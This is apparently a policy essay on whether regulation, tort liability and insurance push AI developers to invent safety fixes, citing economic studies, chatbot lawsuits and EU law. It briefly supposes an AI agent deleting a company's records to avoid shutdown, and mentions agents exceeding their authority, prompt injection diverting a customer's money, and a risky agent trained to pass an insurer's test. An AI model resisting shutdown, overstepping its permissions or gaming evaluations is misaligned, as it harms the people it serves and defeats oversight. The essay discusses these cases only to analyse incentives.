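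Both industries protested, so a regulator can learn almost nothing from protest about whether a standard can be met. A PVC plant could reduce exposure to vinyl chloride in dozens of ways, most of them ordinary engineering, and progress on any of them helped. The electric car, however, depended on a battery that no carmaker knew how to build at a reasonable price. A limit on how often AI agents overstep their permissions looks more like the vinyl chloride limit, while a rule that language models must perfectly separate data from instructions looks, at least for now, like California's electric car requirement.

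### The Porter hypothesis

People who think strict rules can pay for themselves often cite vinyl chloride, because manufacturers saved gas they had previously lost. Porter's hypothesis has two main forms. The weak form holds that well-designed environmental regulation leads to innovation. The strong form adds that the innovation is worth more to the regulated companies than compliance costs them. A narrow form holds that flexible rules that target results stimulate more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

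The weak form has reasonable support. In a 1997 study of American manufacturing industries, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that research spending rose after the cost of complying with environmental rules went up, but they found little evidence that patents rose too. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a safety fix, although patents measure invention imperfectly, and the studies of car emissions and sulphur controls did find more invention. Each of those studies looked at one technology under one very demanding rule, where an effect should be easiest to see.

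The evidence for the strong form is weaker. Paul Lanoie and colleagues surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven rich countries and reported in 2011 that strict policy was associated with more environmental research, but that its direct cost to business performance outweighed the gain from innovation. There are individual successes, such as the ban on chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans, which Lee and colleagues say led to new propellants and pumps that were cheaper than the ones they replaced. But companies spend a lot on resisting regulation, which would be odd if they could usually profit from complying. A legislator should assume that a forced AI safety technique will cost developers money, and should not count on any savings.

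### Marking AI-generated content

The European Union's AI Act has a rule that looks like a technology-forcing standard. Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that a machine can detect that it is artificial. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus amendments give systems already on the market some extra months. Fake content is a good candidate for regulation because it mostly harms people who aren't the developer's customers.

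One way to comply is to attach a label to the file, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A watermark is part of the content itself. In the text method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key splits the possible next words into two lists each time the model writes a word, and the program nudges the model towards one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the words from the favoured list. If half the vocabulary is on that list, an unmarked passage of 200 words should contain about 100 favoured words. A passage with 140 is almost certainly marked, since the odds of that happening by chance are below one in ten million.

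The method works poorly on short answers, which contain too few words for a reliable count, and it can't nudge the model when only one word is correct. Rewording the passage with another program pushes the count back towards half, and anyone running a downloadable model on their own computer can often turn the watermark off. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under fairly plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. Watermarks are therefore better at identifying AI content from people who aren't trying to hide where it came from.

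The law allows for this by requiring marking to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. Unlike Muskie's law, which set a number companies had to reach, it requires only what they can reasonably do. It is therefore mainly a rule about adopting existing techniques, and adoption was far from complete. Google was already watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, but when Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025, only a minority marked their output adequately.

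A regulator could turn the duty into a forcing standard by requiring, for example, that a detector still recognise 90% of marked passages after a specified rewording. That would reward invention, but it might end like California's battery mandate if the theoretical limits matter in practice. Requiring marks to survive ordinary editing therefore looks wiser than requiring them to survive determined attacks.

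### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced a law since July 2023 on software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

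The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing that figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The only pressure it creates to invent a fairer method is the embarrassment of a low score, which depends on employers publishing their results.

In their 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break New York City's law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do, so outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's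 own auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Of the five choices, the city specified what to measure and a deadline, but no level of strictness and hardly any consequence. There is little reason to expect such a rule to produce new techniques.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

Regulators can also choose the wrong companies to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, PNAS, 2026) models this choice. In the simplest version of the model, a developer brings an AI system up to some level of safety, and a deployer may then raise it further. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of its contribution to safety, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

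Suppose revenue equals the final level of safety and the companies split the revenue equally. The table shows what happens under different minimum levels, with all values on the model's arbitrary scale.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
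| 1 for the deployer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to the product's safety however much the developer has contributed. If the developer contributes less, the product is less safe and sells for less, so the developer loses income. A required minimum of 0.49 removes that penalty, because the deployer must make up any shortfall or leave the market, and staying is still barely profitable. The developer can therefore contribute nothing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

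That drop is tiny, but an even weaker rule can lower safety more. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer still prefers to contribute nothing, and safety falls to 0.38. Below 0.375, the developer goes back to its old behaviour and the rule has no effect. Letting the companies renegotiate their revenue shares doesn't solve the problem. In one worked example, Laufer and colleagues let them choose the split that maximises their combined profit, and safety still falls to 0.49, while the developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%.

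A strict rule on the deployer alone raises safety, as the third row shows, but the developer takes all the profit. Setting minimums for both companies achieves the same level of safety and leaves each a third better off than with no rule.

The developer and deployer need a law to do something profitable because neither can trust the other. If the developer voluntarily contributed 0.5, the deployer would do best by adding only 0.25. The deployer's profit would then be 0.313 and the developer's 0.125, which is less than the developer earns now. The developer can predict this, so it doesn't contribute 0.5. A rule that binds both companies works as an enforceable promise. This might be one reason AI companies sometimes ask for regulation, though companies can also want rules that burden their rivals.

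The backfire can't happen if the minimum is at or above the safety level that the market already provides, or if the rule binds only the developer. The June 2025 version of the paper, which adds performance as a second thing to invest in, shows that a backfire is possible whenever companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Because a backfire means companies cut safety investment they would otherwise have made, a weak rule for deployers is riskiest for problems that customers already care about, such as false answers. It can't backfire in this way for misinformation if the market provides no protection against it.

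### Why Tsoy's model shows no backfire

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level never reduces safety. Tsoy points to differences in costs and competition, and the algebra also suggests two more specific reasons.

One difference between the models is how deployers respond when the developer invests too little in safety. In Tsoy's model, deployers raise safety to their own target whether or not there is a rule, so a legal minimum below that target changes nothing. In the other model, the deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer does, and fills a gap only when a legal minimum forces it to.

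The timing of the deal also matters. In Tsoy's model, the companies negotiate fees after the developer has invested, so a developer that invests less collects a lower fee. In the backfire model, the companies agree on their shares before anyone invests, and the deployer bears the extra cost alone.

In Tsoy's model, a modest minimum requirement for the developer does not change final safety while deployers are still buying their own data, because they buy correspondingly less. It can still save the industry money, since one developer's data serves every customer. The minimum raises safety only if it exceeds the deployers' own target.

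Nobody has measured which description is closer to real AI companies, and the answer probably varies. A bank with its own safety team may well improve a weak model until it meets a fixed internal standard, while a small travel agency runs the same few checks on any model it rents. If many deployers resemble the travel agency, a weak rule aimed only at deployers is risky.

A regulator can avoid that risk without knowing which model is right by setting the minimum above the level of safety that products already reach. To do this, the regulator needs a decent measurement of current products, much as the EPA needed to know what engines could do. Setting the minimum this high doesn't guarantee an invention, because neither model includes a level of safety that no known method can reach.

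## Making developers pay for harm

A regulator who sets a minimum standard must decide in advance how safe a product should be. Liability leaves that decision to the developer, which pays afterwards if someone gets hurt. It can also let people who never bought the product seek compensation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes liability under tort law (the civil law of injuries) as America's default way of governing the most advanced AI.

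### Why the type of liability matters

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Suppose a chatbot causes $40 million of harm a year (the figures are invented). A known safeguard, which courts regard as reasonable care, costs $5 million and would cut the harm to $30 million. For another $10 million, the developer could look for a better technique that would cut the harm to $10 million.

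| What the developer does | Spending on safety | Harm that remains | Total cost under negligence | Total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Installs the known safeguard | $5m | $30m | $5m | $35m |
| Also invents the better technique | $15m | $10m | $15m | $25m |

Under a negligence rule, the developer adopts the known safeguard and stops there, because the victims bear the remaining $30 million. Under strict liability, the invention is the cheapest choice if the research works. Success would save $20 million and the research costs $10 million, so the research is worth funding only if its chance of success is better than even. Guerra, Parisi and Pi use similar reasoning in *Liability for robots II* to propose that manufacturers should pay for accidents that nobody's negligence caused, which would give them a reason to fund safety research.

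If the chatbot earns only $20 million a year before these costs, strict liability makes it unprofitable even with the better technique, and the developer will withdraw it. The developer may also delay a safer replacement, because a victim's lawyers could present the redesign as evidence that the original was defective.

In practice, strict liability for products is often less strict than in this example. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, and in many US states a victim who challenges a design must show that a reasonable alternative existed. This is hard to show if nobody has invented a safer design. Developers are then mostly liable for not using what is already known, as they are under negligence.

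Liability also changes which inventions are worth pursuing. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, express this with a simple formula:

x = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H

Here x is the effort a firm puts into a new technology, measured by its chance of success, and the cost of research rises with the square of x. The expected profit before liability is b, the probability of an injury is r, and H is what an injury is likely to cost the firm. N and O stand for the new and old technologies. Suppose one project would cut the probability of injury by 0.2 without raising profit, while another would add 0.3 to profit but raise the probability by 0.2. If H rises from 0.5 to 1, effort on the safer project rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and effort on the riskier one falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so total effort stays the same but more of it goes to safety.

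### The threat of a lawsuit

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), the first large study of liability and research, looked at insurance among large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. It found that firms with higher expected liability costs generally did more research. It estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15% at the average level of cost but lowered it at very high levels. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were designing safer products. But the study is weak evidence of cause, because firms that do a lot of research may also sell newer and riskier products that cost more to insure.

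Malpractice reform provides a better test, because some states changed their laws and others didn't. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) examines limits on what patients could collect from doctors for pain and suffering. Patenting of medical instruments was about 14% lower in states with such limits, according to the economists' summary, published by the Cato Institute. The drop was largest in fields where malpractice claims were most likely. The number of highest-quality patents did not fall, so the lost inventions may have been less valuable than the total suggests.

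The reforms protected doctors, who use the devices, more than the companies that invent them. With less to fear from lawsuits, doctors probably had less reason to buy equipment that helped them avoid mistakes. Similarly, holding a travel agency liable could encourage the developer of its chatbot to invent a fix, as long as the agency will pay for one.

### Implant makers who lost their suppliers

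Liability had the opposite effect when it fell on a company with little to gain from staying in the market. In the 1980s Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants. When its implants failed in large numbers, lawsuits drove Vitek into bankruptcy in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million. Its revenue from these implants had been only a few thousand dollars.

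DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant fall in patenting by the suppliers. In their 2019 draft, implant patents fell by 36% after 1990 compared with patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the subjects of the lawsuits, so the fall was in products such as heart valves and replacement joints. American firms also patented less than foreign firms, which had easier access to other suppliers. This makes it less likely that the fall happened simply because patients had become afraid of implants.

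In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered about four or five years later, but there was no burst of delayed inventions to make up for the lost years. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any harm those devices might have caused.

### Lawsuits that lasted seven years

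The most detailed study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Victims sued 16 of them in 37 groups of lawsuits, with 215,483 individual cases in all. While a case was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to launch a new product in the affected category, which implies that its chance of applying in a given year fell from about 37% to about 22%. Other firms in the category also launched less, but their decline was half as large.

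A typical case lasted about seven years. Launches fell soon after a case began, stayed low until it ended, and had recovered by about the second year afterwards. If firms had only needed time to develop a safer device, launches should have recovered before the longer cases ended, and they didn't. People in the industry confirmed that firms worried about lawyers using a redesign against them.

Patenting did not fall during the lawsuits, and a larger share of patents dealt with safety. Devices that firms launched during and after the lawsuits also had fewer reports of death or injury, both in number and as a share of all reported problems. Galasso and Luo are cautious about the device result because they didn't know how many patients used each device, and doctors may have stopped using some devices on their sickest patients. The patent evidence avoids these problems, but it depends on keywords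 such as "safe" and "failure" in titles and abstracts.

The 40% figure is uncertain too. The estimated decline was only half as large in the comparison with the most closely related products. But two natural experiments, in which the risk of a lawsuit changed for reasons largely unrelated to a firm's plans, gave estimates above 40%, so the decline itself seems real.

### How the studies fit together

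The studies measured different stages of liability. Before a lawsuit, a company can lower its future costs by making a safer product, and the two earlier studies found more research where the threat of liability was greater. Once a lawsuit starts, the company can still do the research, but it has a reason to keep the result off the market. This explains how product launches can fall while patenting does not.

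The implants case was different because DuPont, which had to pay, didn't design the implants and couldn't easily make them safer. It also earned almost nothing by selling to their makers, so the obvious choice was to stop supplying them. Liability is therefore most likely to produce safety fixes when it falls on a company that can reduce the risk and earns enough from the product to keep selling it. It also helps if courts settle claims quickly.

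Most of this evidence comes from American medical devices, which have patents, an expert regulator and detailed records of injuries. Galasso and Luo found that public reports of injuries made lawsuits more likely, but that the 5.8 million reports the FDA collected in an unpublished database between 1999 and 2019 did not. AI developers hold most of the records of their chatbots' conversations, so many victims may never discover that they have a claim.

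### Who should pay when AI causes harm?

Like DuPont, an AI developer sells a general-purpose input to thousands of businesses. If a small medical company pays $50,000 a year for access to a model and one patient's lawsuit could cost millions, the developer may refuse to serve medical companies. But an AI developer can usually make its product safer, unlike DuPont, so exempting AI developers as Congress exempted material suppliers would give up much of the benefit of liability.

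Galasso and Luo argue in *Punishing Robots* that liability should shift towards producers as machines become more autonomous, because users can then do less to prevent accidents. They would keep users partly liable while machines still need supervision, so that users train properly and demand safer designs. Trout (2024) also argues for putting more of the burden on developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, but notes that legal scholars are unsure how much this would discourage innovation.

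A developer that can improve its model may still find it cheaper to keep the model off risky subjects. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) gives the example of false statements about people. A company that can't predict when its chatbot will defame someone might stop it from discussing people, or allow only compliments. Under a negligence rule, it might just add more warnings. These responses reduce the company's legal risk without making the model more accurate.

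### Punitive damages for near misses

Ordinary liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer owns. To address this, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024) that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an AI system causes a harm that is a warning sign of a much larger one.

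Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's records while avoiding a shutdown, costing the company $1 million. Experts conclude that the same behaviour carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm was another $10 million. Under Weil's approach, the court could add that $10 million to the compensation. The developer would then have a financial reason, before any disaster happens, to study why its agents resist shutdown.

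Trout objects in a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would also have to estimate how closely an ordinary accident is related to a catastrophe, which would send developers a noisy signal. Developers might decide that lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Trout prefers a government scheme that charges developers according to their risk.

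The noise is a serious problem. If the experts in the example were wrong by a factor of ten, the extra damages should have been $1 million or $100 million. A rough charge may still be better than none, because without it the developer has almost no financial reason to study the larger risk. But Weil's proposal also makes admitting near misses expensive, so a developer might record fewer of them. The proposal would work better alongside a duty to report incidents.

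### Chatbots and users in crisis

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are the closest thing to a test of how liability affects AI safety. The dates below come from *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* (Thubron), *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), and the companies' announcements.

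| Date | Lawsuits and settlements | Changes to the products |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III | |
| December 2024 | | Character.AI introduces a more restricted model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls and says it is developing age prediction |
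| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits accuse OpenAI of similar harms | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle Garcia's case and four others | OpenAI begins to introduce age prediction |
| February 2026 | | OpenAI removes GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users, from consumer ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| October 2026 | Eight more states and several private plaintiffs sue OpenAI | |

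These suits concern a harm that companies had little market incentive to prevent. Some of the victims weren't users. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a lawsuit about a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT worsened his mental health crisis.

Few of the changes look like inventions. The parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Games consoles had offered parental controls for years, and some schools already used software that scanned pupils' messages for signs of self-harm. Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18 from clues such as the time of day they use ChatGPT. Social media companies had used similar methods, so this was mainly an adaptation. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for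 minors and the removal of GPT-4o withdrew existing services.

OpenAI also retrained its models to respond better to people in distress, with help from mental health clinicians. The retraining probably changed more conversations than the other measures, but it mainly applied known training methods to new examples, much like buying extra safety data in Tsoy's model.

The best available measurement of an effect comes from OpenAI itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That is a substantial improvement, but the comparison covers the models' answers and not what happened to users. It also combines the effect of the retraining with every other difference between the two models. The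 figure does not measure the effect of parental controls or age prediction, and an outside estimate of their effect on self-harm would require data that OpenAI holds.

The lawsuits probably prompted some of these changes. OpenAI announced its parental controls about a week after the Raines sued, and Thubron attributes several changes for teenagers to their case, including a rule that ChatGPT must not discuss suicide with teenage users. He adds that OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month later. But journalists, the Federal Trade Commission and state legislators were also pressing the company, so nobody can say how much was due to liability. The speed of the response suggests that much of the technology already existed or could be built quickly.

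OpenAI changed ChatGPT before the litigation ended, whereas device makers tended to wait. It did so even though many of the cases are in California, whose Supreme Court held in 1974 that people who sue over a defective product may use later design changes as evidence. Software is much quicker to change than a hip implant, and leaving ChatGPT unchanged might have led to more deaths and more lawsuits.

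### What the lawsuits reward

The legal arguments in these cases affect what kind of safety work they encourage. The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days and that this led to her death. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI's rules did not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but gave less weight to the guidance on medical advice. The parents argue in their complaint that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that no court has ruled on the allegations.

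That argument is about a failure to adopt a known safeguard. If it succeeds, the simplest response would be to stop chatbots from discussing prescriptions. This might prevent similar deaths, but it would also deny useful information to people who have no doctor to ask. A chatbot that could reliably recognise dangerous medical advice would be a better fix, but much harder to invent.

The eight states' lawsuits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. A company can avoid that accusation by making safer products or by making fewer claims about safety. Warnings can also help a developer defend itself. In the Raine case, OpenAI pointed out that its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about suicide and told them not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of information.

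Settlements limit what other companies can learn. The terms of the Character.AI settlements were not immediately available, so developers can't use them to estimate how much they might have to pay over a similar death. Without a final judgment, developers also can't be sure which precautions a court would consider adequate.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that a claimant has to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that a product was defective if the company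 refuses. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The directive covers more of the harms in the chatbot cases than the old rules did. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive expressly includes medically recognised psychological harm. But the directive excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. If prompt injection makes an agent send a customer's savings to a thief, the customer will need a different legal claim.

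Two of the rules could affect research. A company remains responsible for a defect caused by a missing safety update, so once someone invents a fix, developers have a reason to add it to products they have already sold. The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence wouldn't cover a problem that experts already know about and can't solve. A developer that sells agents for dangerous work could therefore face claims over prompt injection if a court decides that users were entitled to expect better protection.

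The directive will take effect unevenly because national governments have to write it into their own law. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in October that Germany was well advanced while Spain was at an early stage. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, so any effect on research will take years to measure.

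In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove claims that depend on fault, including some that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. After the accidents with AI agents in 2026, some politicians want to revive it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawn proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided. Italy has already acted alone, and Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes its decree, in force since 30 September 2026, which lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise.

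### Immunity and pre-emption in the United States

American law on AI injuries comes mostly from the states, and developers could escape much of it if Congress overrode it with a federal law (known as pre-emption). In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't abolish state tort law by itself.

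Members of Congress have proposed both more and less liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims over AI tools that professionals such as doctors use, if the developers publish certain information about their models. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI companies under a federal product liability law. Lawyers disagree about whether Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that a chatbot writes.

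In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law pre-empts most state claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices then became less common, and that the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer product launches. This suggests that pre-emption can reduce the delays that litigation causes.

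But those manufacturers had to convince an expert regulator that each device was safe before they received any protection. No American agency reviews AI models in the same way. Immunity without such a review would be more like the malpractice reforms, which reduced patenting because doctors had less reason to pay for safer equipment. To protect AI developers from lawsuits without weakening their incentive to invent fixes, legislators would first have to create a review demanding enough to replace the threat of being sued.

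## Using insurers and private auditors

Insurers and private auditors can carry out demanding safety reviews, as government agencies can. An insurer loses money when a customer's AI system causes harm, so it has a reason to check the system first. Insurance makes the customer pay a premium this year against a rare future loss, and a private audit sets a safety standard the system must meet. Either one rewards safety only if the insurer or auditor can tell a safer system from a riskier one.

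### What a premium rewards

Suppose a travel agency's AI agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a safer agent would have a 0.4% chance (the figures are invented). The expected losses are $100,000 and $40,000 a year. The insurer adds 30% for expenses and profit, and half of its customers use the riskier agent while the other half use the safer one.

| How well the insurer can tell the agents apart | Average premium, riskier agent | Average premium, safer agent | Saving from the safer agent |
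|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | $130,000 | $52,000 | $78,000 |
| Correctly 80% of the time | $105,000 | $77,000 | $28,000 |
| Not at all | $91,000 | $91,000 | $0 |

If the test were perfect, the agency would pay up to $78,000 a year more for the safer agent, and that money could reward a developer for inventing it. A test that is right 80% of the time provides only 36% of this reward, because some risky agents get the low premium and some safe ones get the high premium. A developer could also train a risky agent to pass the test, which would save the agency about $37,000 a year without preventing any harm.

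If the insurer can't tell the agents apart, insurance weakens the incentive to switch. An uninsured agency would save $60,000 a year in expected losses by switching, while an insured agency's premium would stay the same. Insurers limit this problem by making customers pay the first part of each loss, but a law that requires insurance could still weaken the incentive that liability creates.

### Boilers

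Steam boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century America. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. The next year, engineers and businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It insured a boiler only after an inspector had examined it, and inspectors returned regularly to look for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves. An owner who ignored their advice could lose the insurance. The company typically spent more on inspections than on claims.

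Boilers suited this approach. They failed often enough, and in similar enough ways, for inspectors to learn what to look for. One factory's explosion didn't make another's more likely, and the insurer that employed the inspector had to pay if he missed something. American states still accept insurers' inspections in place of their own, which is a good sign that the inspections are useful.

It is harder to say how many explosions the company prevented, because careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance and boilermakers were also switching to better steel. Insurance didn't solve the problem alone. By one widely cited count, at least 10,000 boilers exploded in North America between 1870 and 1910. In 1905 a crack inside a riveted seam, where an ordinary inspection could not reveal it, caused an explosion that killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Massachusetts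 then made rules for building boilers, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code. Explosions became much rarer as states adopted the code.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has been more disappointing. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues studied documents that insurers filed with American regulators, and reported in 2019 that many insurers charged a flat rate and only the more sophisticated ones took account of a customer's security practices. In 2021 Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan of RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

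Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires, and customers didn't always answer them accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a customer that had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from their phone. Travelers alleged that the customer used it only for its firewall.

Past claims were also a poor guide to future ones, because hackers change their methods. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that victims' lawyers often restrict breach reports to keep them out of court, which makes it harder for insurers to learn which safeguards failed. While the business was profitable, an insurer that made strict demands risked losing customers to one that didn't.

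Around 2020, ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's data and demand payment, made cyber insurance much less profitable. Insurers responded by raising prices, and many began to require multi-factor authentication. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers' caution with making this safeguard standard. They probably helped, although regulators and software companies were recommending it too. But insurers were promoting the use of an existing technology, which companies had been selling since the 1980s.

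### The market for AI insurance

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and the National Law Review points out that it leaves insurers and customers unsure what a policy will pay for. Silent cover also gives customers little reason to choose safer AI, since the insurer hasn't priced the risk.

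Some insurers are now removing that cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 removes it for injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, said in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

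An exclusion returns the loss to the company that uses the AI. That may make a solvent company more careful, but it doesn't tell the company which system is safer, as a good premium would. A few specialist policies do put a price on AI risk:

| Insurer | What the policy covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | Injury, property damage and advertising claims involving small and medium-sized businesses' AI | On sale since March 2026 |
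| QBE | Fines under the EU AI Act | The customer must show that it follows the Act's governance rules |
| Cowbell | Losses and claims when the AI agents of small and medium-sized American businesses exceed their authority, leak data or give unsafe answers | On sale from 1 January 2027 |

HSB is the old Hartford boiler company. Cowbell's policy also covers money that an AI agent sends to the wrong place, according to the National Law Review.

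These policies are small compared with what the largest developers might owe. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that those developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". If a developer faced a $5 billion claim, a $50 million policy would cover 1% of it, and the developer's incentive to prevent the harm would come almost entirely from the 99% it would have to pay itself.

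Before agreeing to cover an AI system, insurers often run simulations to see how frequently it makes mistakes. These simulations are the closest equivalent to a boiler inspection and are more informative than a questionnaire. But insurers have too few claims so far to know whether systems that do well in the simulations cause fewer losses. Developers also update their models far more often than factories replaced their boilers, so a result can quickly go out of date.

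### Why a shared model is hard to insure

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, the chance of paying more than twice that is less than 1 in 500, so the insurer needs only modest reserves.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a single fault in it would cause all the claims. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. If keeping $1 billion available costs 5% a year, that adds $50 million to the total annual premiums, and each customer pays about $60,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $10,000.

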